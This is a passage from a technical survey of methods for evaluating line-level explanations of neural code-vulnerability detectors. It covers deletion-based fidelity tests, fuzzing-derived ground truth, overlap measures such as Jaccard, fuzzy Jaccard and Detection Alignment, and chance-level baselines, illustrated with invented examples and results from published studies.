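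Reasonable scoring methods can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the input of 1, while Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, split it equally between the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice somewhat subjective. The methods could disagree in the same way about a flaw that requires both an unchecked length and a copy.

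Signed scores also complicate the rescaling. Suppose three lines score 0.6, 0 and −0.2. Subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range gives 1, 0.25 and 0, so a line with no effect gets a quarter of the top score. Taking absolute values first gives 1, 0 and 0.33, so a line that made the function look safe gets a positive score. Setting negative scores to zero first gives 1, 0 and 0, which suits a test of which lines led the detector to answer "vulnerable".

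### The deletion test

If the high-scoring lines drove the prediction, removing them should change it. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks in which people marked the text that supports each answer, provides the usual names for two versions of this test. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the chosen lines are gone, and sufficiency is the fall when only those lines remain:

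$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

In these formulas, r is the set of chosen lines and p is the probability of the detector's original answer. A faithful set of lines should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so the name "sufficiency" is a little misleading.

Suppose a detector gives `parse_record`, the function with the unchecked `memcpy`, a probability of 0.92, and an attribution method ranks lines 3 and 4 highest. The invented results below compare this pair with randomly chosen pairs of lines.

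| Lines | p without them | Comprehensiveness | p with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Random pair, average | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

Removing lines 3 and 4 lowers the probability by 0.35 more than removing a random pair, and the two lines are almost sufficient on their own. These results are decent evidence that the method found what the detector used. Without the random pairs for comparison, 0.55 would be hard to interpret, because removing a third of a short function may disturb the detector regardless of what the lines contain.

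The two numbers can also conflict. If a function has several unsafe calls, comprehensiveness for the top-scoring one may be close to zero even though the score was right. Sufficiency is then the better guide, but it always improves if the set includes every line. *BAGEL* (2022) makes this point about explanations in general. Comparisons between methods should therefore use the same number of lines or, better, the same number of tokens.

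A more serious difficulty is that the altered function may be unlike any code in the detector's training data. Without line 3, `len` has no declaration and `parse_record` no longer compiles. Keeping only lines 3 and 4 leaves a fragment with no function around it. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that, with images, a score may drop simply because the network has never processed anything similar. They found no empirical test that could separate this effect from a fault in the model or the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead.

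Several precautions reduce the problem:

- Replace the tokens with mask tokens instead of deleting them. In a function longer than the 512-token limit, deletion also pulls later lines into the input, so the detector reads code that it hadn't read before.
- Repeat the test with harmless code in place of the lines, such as a declaration that sets `len` to a small constant. A fall that occurs with both replacements is more convincing.
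- Compare the result with random lines of similar length, since long lines take more text with them.

### Ten explanation methods on seven detectors

In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran both the deletion test and the comparison with labelled lines on seven detectors, none of which was a transformer. DeepWuKong, IVDetect, Reveal and Devign use graph neural networks, which process code as a graph of connected elements. VulDeePecker, SySeVR and TokenLSTM use recurrent networks.

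Cheng and colleagues used GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, GNN-LRP, GradCAM and DeepLift with the graph detectors. For the recurrent detectors, they used SHAP, LRP, gradient times input, LIME and a separate version of DeepLift. LIME fits a simple linear model to the detector's outputs on altered copies of the input.

Their fidelity score is the same measure as comprehensiveness. It is the average fall in probability after they altered the top 1, 3, 5 or 7 tokens or graph nodes. They also tried keeping only the top nodes of a graph, but on real code even randomly chosen nodes scored well this way, so they relied mainly on removal.

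Coverage is the share of labelled tokens or nodes that appear among the highest-scoring ones. Cheng and colleagues computed it separately for triggering lines, where the unsafe operation happens, and fixing lines, which the repair changes. In one example, a program copies about 100 bytes from a buffer that holds 50. The triggering line is the `memmove` call that copies them. The fixing lines are the three that set up the buffer, because the repair makes it bigger. The study's examples came from SARD, a database of mostly synthetic test programs, and from BigVul, where only fixing lines had labels. The study used only functions that the detector had correctly flagged.

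With GNNExplainer on IVDetect, fidelity on SARD was 74–92%, while coverage ranged from 7% to 64% for triggering lines and from 18% to 66% for fixing lines. Cheng and colleagues infer that high fidelity doesn't guarantee relevance to the flaw. However, much of the range in coverage probably comes from the number of nodes selected, since a single node can't cover several labelled lines. In a later run on a subset of SARD, coverage of triggering lines was 3% for the top node and 68% for the top seven.

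Fidelity instead fell in that run, from 90% with one node masked to 57% with seven, so masking more of the graph lowered the probability less. This is hard to explain if each extra node was evidence of a flaw. The heavily masked graphs may have been so unlike real code that the detector's output meant little.

LIME on the recurrent detectors gives a clearer comparison. These are the results for the top seven tokens, with random tokens as a control:

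| Detector and data | Fidelity | Fidelity, random | Fixing-line coverage | Coverage, random | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SySeVR, SARD | 0.86 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| TokenLSTM, SARD | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| VulDeePecker, SARD | 0.65 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| TokenLSTM, BigVul | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| SySeVR, BigVul | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.28 |
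| VulDeePecker, BigVul | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.23 |

On BigVul, deleting the tokens that LIME chose for VulDeePecker lowered the predicted probability by 0.39, compared with 0.01 for random tokens, but LIME's tokens covered the fixing lines no better than random tokens did. BigVul's labels are poor, which could partly explain this, but on SARD the coverage was also much closer to the random figure than to the maximum. LIME found tokens that affected the detectors, but most of them were outside the fixing lines.

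Cheng and colleagues also masked the labelled lines directly, which tests a detector's reliance on them without an attribution method. For three detectors on part of SARD, masking the triggering lines lowered the probability by 0.03 to 0.14, while masking the fixing lines lowered it by 0.18 to 0.53. Their explanation is that the triggering line usually appears in both the vulnerable and the repaired version, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The same would apply to the `memcpy` in `parse_record`, so relying on it would do little to help a detector trained on such pairs, even though it is the line most people would label.

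They then retrained those three detectors on pairs of functions that differed mainly in the fixing lines. Coverage of those lines rose for most methods, but fidelity usually fell. For SHAP on TokenLSTM, coverage by the top seven tokens rose from 0.21 to 0.34, while fidelity fell from 0.64 to 0.52. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for judging explanations in this field.

That conclusion confuses faithfulness with plausibility. Fidelity is meant to measure whether the scores reflect what the detector relies on. If the detector relies on something other than the flaw, a faithful method should have high fidelity and low coverage. The lack of correlation is a problem only if the scores are meant to locate flaws. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't rigorously study whether the explanations describe the models accurately.

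They also altered one to three random tokens or nodes at a time and looked at the changes that flipped a detector's answer. Depending on the detector, 43% to 90% of these changes touched no triggering or fixing line. These figures need to be compared with the share of all changes that missed those lines, because the lines make up a small part of the code and most random changes miss them anyway.

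The strongest evidence against the detectors came from functions repaired by hand, and it used neither scores nor line labels. Cheng and colleagues took 100 correctly flagged functions from each of six groups in SARD and repaired them in ways that the dataset doesn't use. In the `memmove` example, the dataset's repair enlarges the source buffer, while one hand-made repair copies only 50 bytes and another shrinks the destination. The detectors classified only 10% to 32% of the hand-repaired functions as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points below their accuracy on the dataset's own repairs. Unfamiliar tokens can't explain the drop, because the hand-made repairs used only tokens that already occurred in SARD.

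One of the repairs may be faulty. As printed, the version with the smaller destination still contains the later statement `dest[100-1] = '\0'`, which writes past the end of a 50-byte array, so a detector would be right to flag it. If other repairs contain similar mistakes, the true error rate is lower. Such mistakes would have to be very common to explain the whole drop, though, and the other printed repair looks sound.

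### Crashes instead of labels

In *Hunting for Truth* (2023), Ganz, Rall and colleagues used directed fuzzing because they wanted a standard that depends on neither the detector nor the developer's fix. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs to make it crash, and a directed fuzzer favours inputs that bring execution closer to chosen lines.

For each function, they gave the fuzzer the ten lines that an explanation method ranked highest and let it run for an hour. They then replayed each crash in a debugger. They counted crashes relative to the number of program paths explored, checked how many highlighted lines ran before the crash, and measured how close those lines were to the crash site, which they call local ground truth. The test programs were Libxml2, Libming and Giflib, with 142 vulnerable versions in total.

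| Scores | Highlighted lines reached | Time from line to crash |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 15.5% | 0.084 s |
| SmoothGrad | 11.1% | 0.077 s |
| VulDeeLocator | 10.5% | 0.094 s |
| PGExplainer | 10.0% | 0.088 s |
| LineVul | 10.0% | 0.084 s |
| GradCAM | 9.3% | 0.097 s |
| Random lines | 8.2% | 0.124 s |

The line scores for Devign and ReVeal came from SmoothGrad, GradCAM, GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, while those for LineVul and VulDeeLocator came from the models' own attention. The lines highlighted by LineVul, the only transformer of the four, were closer to the crash than random lines but barely more likely to be on the path to it. The random lines came from functions known to contain bugs, which made the comparison demanding.

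The deletion test ranked the methods differently, with LineVul doing up to 400% better than the separate explanation methods. Ganz and colleagues argue that the test is flawed because it uses the same detector to produce the scores and to judge them. They give the analogy of a model that recognises boats by the water around them. Removing the water lowers the model's accuracy, so an explanation that points to the water does well on the deletion test.

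This is a fair complaint if the goal is to find bugs. But the comparison with labelled lines needs a faithful explanation, which should show the water because the model relied on it. In an example from Ganz and colleagues, removing lines 6 and 8 from a vulnerable Libxml2 function and its helper stopped ReVeal from flagging the code, while removing line 26, which is close to the crash, didn't. The crash supports the method that chose the nearby line, but the deletion result is better evidence of what ReVeal relied on.

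Fuzzing is more useful here as a source of labels. A crash site doesn't depend on how a developer repaired the bug or on unrelated edits in the same commit. But fuzzing finds only flaws that cause a crash within the time limit, so it would usually leave a missing permission check unlabeled.

### Whether ground truth can judge an explanation

Faber and colleagues (2021) make a more general objection in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, a paper on explanations for graph neural networks. Researchers often build artificial graphs around a known pattern, train a network to recognise it, and score an explanation lower if it misses the pattern, even though the network may have learned to solve the task in another way.

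*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises several ways that comparing explanations with a known pattern can go wrong. Suppose a network is trained to distinguish graphs with pattern A from graphs with pattern B. It can learn to detect only B and output "A" by default, using a constant in its final layer. No explanation method will then find pattern A, because the network doesn't use it. A trivial method, such as choosing the nearest nodes, may also match the pattern by luck, and a poorly trained network may not have learned the pattern at all.

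The language model in *Dissecting the Black Box* seemed to flag functions partly because signs of safety were missing, so it may work by default in a similar way.

Part of the pattern may also be enough for a correct prediction. In one common benchmark, the pattern is a "house", a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction almost as often as the whole house, so an explanation that marks only the triangle may be accurate and still get a lower score.

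Faber and colleagues built three artificial datasets meant to avoid these problems, and *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) provides a tool for generating more. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* proposes searching for the smallest pattern that suffices for the particular trained network and using that as the ground truth. This seems the best approach because the ground truth depends on the network being tested, but it again relies on the deletion test, with its unnatural inputs.

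*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found that, on three datasets with known patterns, rankings based on ground truth agreed closely with rankings based on whether the explanation was necessary and sufficient for the prediction. This is reassuring for tasks where networks learn the intended pattern, but the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that vulnerability detection often isn't such a task.

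The objection supports Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against testing faithfulness with human labels. Researchers can still use labelled lines to judge a detector if the evidence for faithfulness comes from another source, such as the deletion test. The table below assumes the labels are sound and counts overlap as high only if it is clearly above chance.

| Do the scores reflect the decision? | Overlap with labelled lines | What follows |
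|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | The detector relied on the labelled lines. It may still react to every `strcpy`, safe or unsafe. |
| Yes | Low | The detector relied mostly on other lines. They may contain a spurious cue or code related to the flaw, so someone has to read them. |
| No | High | Nothing about the detector. The method may favour long lines or function calls, which often carry the labels. |
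| No | Low | Nothing about the detector. Try another attribution method before drawing a conclusion. |

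## Measuring overlap between scored lines and labelled lines

Once every line has a score, the next step is to measure how well the scores agree with the labels. Some measures take only the highest-scoring lines and check which of them the dataset labels. Others use all the scores. Depending on the measure, the same scores for the same function can give any value from 0 to 1.

Take an invented function with ten lines that a detector has correctly flagged as vulnerable:

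| Line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Labelled | | | | yes | | | yes | | | |

Line 8 ranks first, followed by the two labelled lines, 4 and 7.

### Comparing two sets of lines

Let A be the k highest-scoring lines and B the g labelled lines. Precision is the share of A that the dataset labels, and recall is the share of B that A includes. F1 combines them, as it does for whole functions, and the Jaccard index divides the intersection by the union:

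$$P = \frac{|A \cap B|}{k}, \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap B|}{g}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2|A \cap B|}{k+g}, \qquad J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The top two lines in the example are 8 and 4. They share one line with the labelled set {4, 7}, and the two sets together contain three lines, so the Jaccard index is 1/3. Adding line 7 to the top lines raises the index to 2/3.

| Lines kept | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard | Highest possible Jaccard |
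|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 4/5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 2/5 | 1 | 4/7 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 10 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The last column follows from the sizes of the sets. The intersection can't be larger than the smaller set, and the union can't be smaller than the larger one, so

$$J \le \frac{\min(k, g)}{\max(k, g)}$$

A top-3 Jaccard of 2/3 is therefore the best possible result for this function. BigVul averages about four labelled lines per vulnerable function. With four labelled lines, the top-10 Jaccard can't exceed 0.4. Setting k equal to g for each function removes this limit and also makes precision, recall and F1 equal.

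F1 and Jaccard contain the same information about a single function. The union has k + g − |A∩B| lines, so k + g = |A∩B|(1 + J)/J whenever the sets overlap. Substituting this into the formula for F1 gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

Each Jaccard value corresponds to exactly one F1 value (1/3 to 1/2, for example), but averages of the two measures over several functions can rank detectors differently. Suppose one detector has a Jaccard of 0.5 on each of two functions, and another has 1 and 0.1. The second has the higher average Jaccard, 0.55 against 0.50, but the lower average F1, 0.59 against 0.67. A study that reports only one of the two measures should therefore choose it before computing the results.

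Tied scores also need a rule. Lines 3 and 9 both score 0.3, so either could take fifth place. A program that breaks ties by line number ranks the earlier line higher. This matters most when many lines score 0, as they do when the input limit cuts off the end of a function.

### Finding the first labelled line

Someone who reads the lines in order of score mainly wants to reach the flaw quickly. Hit@k counts a success if at least one labelled line is among the k highest-scoring lines. In the example, Hit@1 fails because the top line, line 8, has no label, and Hit@2 succeeds because the second line has one.

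Fu and Tantithamthavorn evaluate LineVul with Top-10 accuracy, the share of functions with at least one labelled line among their ten highest-scoring lines. They also count initial false alarms, the unlabelled lines an analyst reads before the first labelled one. The example has one initial false alarm and passes the Top-10 test, but any ten-line function with a labelled line would pass that test whatever its scores.

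Fu and Tantithamthavorn acknowledge that Top-10 accuracy is a problem for short functions, because a labelled line in a function of fewer than ten lines is always in the top ten. In BigVul, 1,840 of the 10,900 vulnerable functions (17%) are this short. LineVul's Top-10 accuracy is 65%. If the tested functions include the same proportion of short ones, and all of those have a labelled line, they contribute about 17 of the 65 percentage points however the lines are scored. The accuracy on the longer functions would be about 58%. They also tried Top-3 and Top-5 accuracy, and attention still did better than the other scoring methods.

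LineVul's rankings have a median of 1 initial false alarm and a Top-10 accuracy of 65%. In at least half of the functions, the analyst reads no more than one wrong line before reaching a vulnerable one, but in 35% of them the first ten lines are all wrong. The median doesn't show that second group, so it's better to report the whole distribution.

Yan and colleagues use both Hit@k and Hit@k%, which checks the top k% of a program's statements instead of a fixed number. Hit@k% adjusts for length, but the top 30% is three lines in a ten-line function and 60 lines in a 200-line one, which is a lot to read.

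The study's labels mark both the source of a dangerous value and the sink that uses it, so a hit can be defined in more than one way. One rule requires either the source or the sink to rank near the top, while another requires the average of their two ranks to be near the top. For the study's graph neural network, 63% of vulnerable programs passed the first rule at the top 30% and only 18% passed the second. A claim that a model "hits" the flaw therefore means little unless the rule is also given.

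Fu and Tantithamthavorn define two more measures for a whole test set. They sort the functions by their predicted probability of being vulnerable, then sort the lines within each flagged function by score.

- Effort@20%Recall is the share of all lines that an analyst has to read to find 20% of the vulnerable ones. For LineVul it is 0.75%, or about 3,790 of 504,886 lines.
- Recall@1%LOC is the share of all the vulnerable lines in the test set that an analyst finds by reading the first 1% of lines. For LineVul it is 24%.

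About 0.88% of the lines in BigVul are vulnerable. If the same is true of the test set, a perfect ordering would reach 20% recall after 0.18% of the lines, and a little under a quarter of the lines read by an analyst using LineVul would be vulnerable, which would be useful in practice. But both measures depend on how well the detector ranks both functions and lines, so a detector that ranks vulnerable functions first can do well with mediocre line scores.

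More recent work often uses the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC). For a single function, this is the probability that a randomly chosen labelled line scores higher than a randomly chosen unlabelled one, with ties counting as half. In the example, lines 4 and 7 each score higher than seven of the eight unlabelled lines, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.88. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

*ANVIL* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUC, Top-3 accuracy and a normalised form of the mean first rank, which is the average position of the first labelled line. The method hides one line at a time, has a language model fill the gap, and scores the line higher the more the original differs from the model's prediction. On Magma, a benchmark with 138 real vulnerabilities, the best AUC was 0.615.

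Wang and colleagues calculated this figure from 256 vulnerable lines and 256 others, pooled across the dataset. Pooling makes sense for their scores because a score means the same thing in every function. If attention scores have been rescaled so that the top line of every function gets a 1, researchers should instead calculate the AUC within each function and then average across functions.

A high AUC can also mean that a reader has to check many unlabelled lines before reaching a labelled one. In a function with 200 lines and one labelled line, an AUC of 0.88 means that about 24 unlabelled lines rank above the labelled one.

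### Fuzzy Jaccard

Every measure with a cut-off treats a line just below the cut-off as if it had no score. The top-2 comparison ignores line 7's score of 0.5, although it is close to line 4's 0.6. The fuzzy Jaccard index avoids this by letting a line belong to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. It takes the smaller of each line's two memberships and uses their sum in place of the size of the intersection, then does the same with the larger memberships for the union.

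*Fuzzy Jaccard Index* (Petković, Škrlj and colleagues, 2020) proposed the version that Pintore and colleagues cite as their inspiration, though they cite the paper's 2021 journal edition. Petković and colleagues wanted to compare two rankings of the same items, such as two methods' rankings of more than 20,000 genes by their relevance to cancer. The plain Jaccard index jumped up and down as they changed k, even when the two methods gave the top genes similar scores.

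Their index keeps a cut-off but softens it. The top k items have a membership of 1. Any other item's membership is its score divided by the score of the k-th item:

$$\mu(i) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \text{ is among the top } k \\ r_i / r_{(k)} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The sums then run only over items that are in the top k of at least one ranking. For the ten-line function with k = 2, the second-highest score is 0.6, so line 7 gets a membership of 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. Treating the labels as the other ranking, with 1 for a labelled line and 0 for the rest, leaves three lines to compare:

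| Line | Membership from scores | Membership from labels | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 1.83 | 3 |

The result is 1.83/3 = 0.61, compared with 0.33 for the plain Jaccard index. Petković and colleagues point out that their index is never lower than the plain one for the same k.

The simpler form used for line scores has no cut-off, so the sums include every line. Each line's membership is its rescaled score. In the example, the smaller values add up to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The larger values add up to 2 + 2.4 = 4.4, with 2 from the two labelled lines and 2.4 from the scores of the other eight. The fuzzy Jaccard index is 1.1/4.4 = 0.25, which is lower than the plain top-2 Jaccard.

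The advantage of including every line shows when scores barely differ. If all ten lines had nearly the same score, the result without the cut-off would be only 0.2, while the index from Petković and colleagues with k = 2 would be at least about 0.5, whichever two lines came first. The higher value suits their purpose, since two rankings with almost equal scores are similar, but it doesn't suit a test of whether a detector singled out the flaw. The disadvantage of including every line is that small scores on many irrelevant lines can outweigh a high score on the right one.

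### Detection Alignment

Pintore and colleagues use this form in Detection Alignment (DA). The calculation has six steps:

1. Run the detector on every vulnerable function in the test set.
2. If it classifies a function as harmless, record a DA of 0 for that function.
3. For the other functions, calculate the line scores and rescale them to between 0 and 1.
4. Give every labelled line a membership of 1 and every other line a membership of 0.
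5. Divide the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger values, line by line.
6. Average the results over all vulnerable functions, including the zeros.

Because the labels are all 0 or 1, the formula in step 5 simplifies. If $S_{in}$ is the total score of the labelled lines and $S_{out}$ is the total score of the others,

$$DA = \frac{S_{in}}{g + S_{out}} = \frac{S_{in}}{g} \times \frac{g}{g + S_{out}}$$

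The first factor is the average score of the labelled lines. The second is the highest DA the function could have had, given the scores on its other lines. In the ten-line function, they are 0.55 and 0.45, and their product is 0.25.

DA reaches 1 only if every labelled line scores 1 and every other line scores 0. This is practically impossible with attention, because softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every line with a token scores above 0. Subtracting the lowest score from all lines brings the lowest-scoring line to 0 but usually leaves the others above it.

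The second factor can dominate the result. In the BigVul function with the `strcpy` flaw on line 14, the detector gave its high scores to lines 1, 15, 17, 18 and 19. Line 14 scores 0.3538 and the union is 8.3921, so DA is 0.3538/8.3921 = 0.042. Pintore and colleagues take this as a sign that non-vulnerable lines drove the prediction.

If line 14 had scored 1, the highest possible score, and all the other scores had stayed the same, the union would still be 8.3921, because the label already counts line 14 as 1. DA would rise only to 1/8.3921 = 0.12. That is close to the average Pintore and colleagues report for several whole detectors, so a detector could have an average of that size even if labelled lines often tied for the highest score.

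The five highlighted lines are only part of what limits DA. The lines other than 14 have a total score of 7.39. The five can account for at most 5 of that, so at least 2.39 comes from unremarkable lines. Even if the five had scored 0 and line 14 had scored 1, DA could not have exceeded 1/3.39, or 0.29. Moderate scores on unremarkable lines add to the union, and a longer function has more such lines.

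Pintore and colleagues suspect that the detector associates `memcpy`, which is on line 18, with vulnerabilities, because `memcpy` is far more common than `strcpy` in Devign's vulnerable functions (766 against 36). But `memcpy` is missing from 92% of those functions. A direct test would be to replace line 18 with a loop that copies the same bytes and check whether the predicted probability of a vulnerability falls.

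Reporting both factors alongside DA would help. For the `strcpy` function, they are 0.35 and 0.12. The first means that the labelled line scored about a third as high as the top line, which is a fair reason to doubt the detector. The second reflects how widely the method spread its scores, which may have more to do with summed attention and the length of the function than with the detector.

### Vulnerable functions that the detector misses

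The rule in step 2 exists because, when a detector classifies a vulnerable function as harmless, there is no prediction of "vulnerable" for its line scores to explain. A line that scores high in that case may be the one that made the function look safe.

Pintore and colleagues give an example from code that allocates memory for hardware devices. The flaw is on line 4, but the detector misses it and gives line 8 the highest score. They report an intersection of 0 and a union of 1. These figures result from setting every line score to 0, not from the scores they describe, because the label on line 4 and a score of 1 on line 8 would alone give a union of 2. The DA of 0 therefore shows only that the detector missed the function, although the paper attributes it to the attention on line 8.

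Averaging these zeros with the other results mixes detection with localisation. The overall average is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector finds, multiplied by the average DA on those functions:

| | Vulnerable functions found | Average DA on those found | Overall DA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Detector B | 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |

These two invented detectors have the same overall DA but very different problems. Detector A finds most flaws but spreads its scores over other lines. Detector B misses most flaws, but when it finds one, its scores match the labels much better than A's.

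The rule also gives an advantage to detectors that flag too much. DA uses only vulnerable functions, so false alarms don't lower the score, and a detector that flags every function never gets an automatic zero. In the BigVul test set, 1,055 of the 18,864 functions are vulnerable, so flagging every function would give an F1 of only 0.11. The three detectors that Pintore and colleagues trained on Devign have F1 scores of 0.10 to 0.13 on this test set, so they may be flagging nearly every function.

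The alternative is to report separately the share of vulnerable functions found and the average DA on those functions. Fu and Tantithamthavorn similarly calculate LineVul's Top-10 accuracy and initial false alarms only for correctly detected functions. However, two detectors may find different functions. If one finds mostly short functions, its unions will be smaller and its DA will tend to be higher. A fair comparison therefore also needs each detector's average DA on the functions that both find.

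### Near misses

None of these overlap measures accounts for how close a scored line is to a labelled one, so if the top-scored lines are 3 and 5 and the labelled line is 4, the result counts as a complete miss. For a reviewer, this is almost as good as a hit, since anyone who reads lines 3 and 5 will also notice line 4.

A tolerance window counts a selected line as correct if it is within a set distance of a labelled one. Suppose lines 3 and 5 are selected and only line 4 is labelled. With a window of one line, both match line 4, so precision is 1/2 if each labelled line can have only one match and 1 if it can have several.

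Even a small window can also cover most of a short function. In the ten-line function, a window of one line around lines 4 and 7 covers lines 3 to 8, or six of the ten lines. Line 8 now counts as a hit, so Hit@1 succeeds. A window of two covers eight lines, so random scores would usually succeed as well. Any result with a window therefore needs a chance level calculated with the same window.

A milder version gives partial credit to the lines next to a labelled line, such as a membership of 0.5 instead of 0. In the example, this raises the sum of the smaller values from 1.1 to 2.3 and the sum of the larger values from 4.4 to 5.2. The fuzzy Jaccard index therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.44, although the detector's scores are the same.

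Distance in lines is also a poor guide to relevance. A neighbouring line may be a comment or an unrelated statement, while the line that sets the dangerous value may be 15 lines away. In the example from Chakraborty and colleagues, the flaw was on line 20 and the detector relied on lines 3, 7 and 19, so only line 19 falls within a one-line window. Also counting the lines that supply data to the labelled line would include all three, but this requires tracing how data moves through the function.

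Whole statements are a better unit than lines when a statement covers several lines:

```c
memcpy(buf,
       src + 4,
       len);
```

If a fix changes only `len`, the dataset labels the third line. A detector that gives its highest score to the first line has still found the right call, but this counts as a miss unless the three lines are grouped into one statement. Pintore and colleagues point out that DA works with other units, such as groups of tokens that form one element of the code, if the labels use the same units. Grouping by statement wouldn't help with lines 3, 4 and 5 if each were a separate statement.

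Evaluators can also measure overlap at two levels and keep both results. *From Trace to Line* (2025) introduces a benchmark for language-model agents that look for flaws in whole projects. The agent first has to find the right chunk of code, with boundaries that follow the program's syntax, and then the exact lines. An answer with the right chunk but the wrong lines passes at the first level and fails at the second, so evaluators don't have to decide how much partial credit to give a near miss.

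### Which measure suits which question

Two invented ten-line functions, each with one labelled line, show how far the measures can diverge. In the first function, the labelled line scores 1 and the other nine score 0.95. Hit@1 succeeds and there are no initial false alarms, but DA is only 1/9.55 = 0.10. In the second, the labelled line scores 0.95, one other line scores 1, and the rest score 0. Hit@1 fails, but DA is 0.95/2 = 0.48.

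Someone choosing which line to read first would prefer the first result, because it leads them straight to the flawed line. But it is poor evidence that the detector relied on the flaw, since nine other lines had almost the same score. The second result is better evidence of that reliance, even though the reader starts with a wrong line.

The table below gives suitable measures for several questions, with their values for the original ten-line function.

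| Question | Measure | Value |
|---|---|---|
| How many wrong lines does a reviewer read first? | Initial false alarms | 1 |
| How many of the labelled lines are in the top three? | Recall with k = 3 | 1 |
| Do labelled lines usually outscore the others? | AUC within the function | 0.88 |
| How much of the total score is on labelled lines? | Share of the total score | 0.31 |
| Do the labelled lines score high and the others low? | Fuzzy Jaccard (DA) | 0.25 |

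Initial false alarms are the most direct measure for finding flaws, and recall matters when a repair depends on more than one line. Ranking measures still don't give the reviewer a stopping point. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues address this with LocVul, which trains a second model to write out the vulnerable lines of a flagged function. This produces a definite set of lines, so precision, recall and Jaccard can be calculated without choosing k. But those lines come from the second model, so their overlap with the labels isn't evidence of what the detector relied on.

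The share of the total score that falls on labelled lines is the easiest measure to interpret when judging what a detector relied on. In the example it is 1.1/3.5 = 0.31, so 69% of the relevance is on unlabelled lines. Unlike DA, the share stays the same when all the scores are divided by their maximum, but it changes when the minimum is subtracted, so researchers should calculate it before rescaling, with any negative scores set to zero. Both the share and DA fall as functions get longer, and neither can be called low until it has been compared with the value that uninformative scores would produce on the same functions.

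## Working out what uninformative scores would get

Al Debeyan and colleagues used integrated gradients to score the lines of the 937 vulnerable BigVul functions that LineVul had flagged. They treated every line with a positive total score as contributing to the prediction. These lines included 62% of those labelled vulnerable, from which the researchers concluded that 38% of the predictions weren't based on the vulnerable lines. But they don't report how many lines had a positive total score. If 62% of all lines had one, choosing that many lines at random would also find about 62% of the labelled lines.

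An overlap figure therefore needs a chance level beside it, which for most measures takes only a short calculation.

### Chance levels for each measure

If we randomly shuffle the line scores of a function with L lines, g of them labelled vulnerable, each line's expected score is the function's mean score. The labelled lines' expected share of the total score is therefore g/L. The top k lines have an expected precision of g/L and an expected recall of k/L, and the expected AUC is 0.5.

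The fuzzy Jaccard index, which Detection Alignment (DA) averages over functions, takes slightly more work. If every line scores 1, the smaller values add up to g and the larger ones to L, so the index is g/L. If the scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, they average 0.5, and the index is about

$$\frac{g/2}{g + (L-g)/2} = \frac{g}{L+g}$$

This is an approximation because it divides one average by another. For shuffled scores with an average of m, the exact chance level lies between two limits:

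$$\frac{gm}{g + (L-g)m} \;\le\; \text{chance level} \;\le\; \frac{g}{L}$$

The upper limit holds because no line scores more than 1, so the fuzzy Jaccard index can't exceed the labelled lines' share of the total score, which averages g/L over shuffles. The lower limit holds because the index rises faster as that share grows, so its average over shuffles is at least its value when the labelled lines get their average share.

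The ten-line function with labels on lines 4 and 7 had a fuzzy Jaccard index of 0.25. Its scores average 0.35, so the limits on the average index expected by chance are 0.15 and 0.20. Two labels can be placed on ten lines in 45 ways, and the index averages 0.153 over all of them. The index for the real placement is above that average, but nine of the 45 placements give 0.25 or more, so one function is weak evidence that the scores are informative.

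For the top-k Jaccard index with k = g, the chance level is a hypergeometric average, which weights each possible number of shared lines x by its probability:

$$\sum_{x=0}^{g} \frac{\binom{g}{x}\binom{L-g}{g-x}}{\binom{L}{g}} \cdot \frac{x}{2g-x}$$

With L = 10 and g = 2, the top two lines include no labelled line in 28 of the 45 cases, one in 16 cases and both in one case. The index is 0, 1/3 and 1 respectively, and its average over the 45 cases is 0.14.

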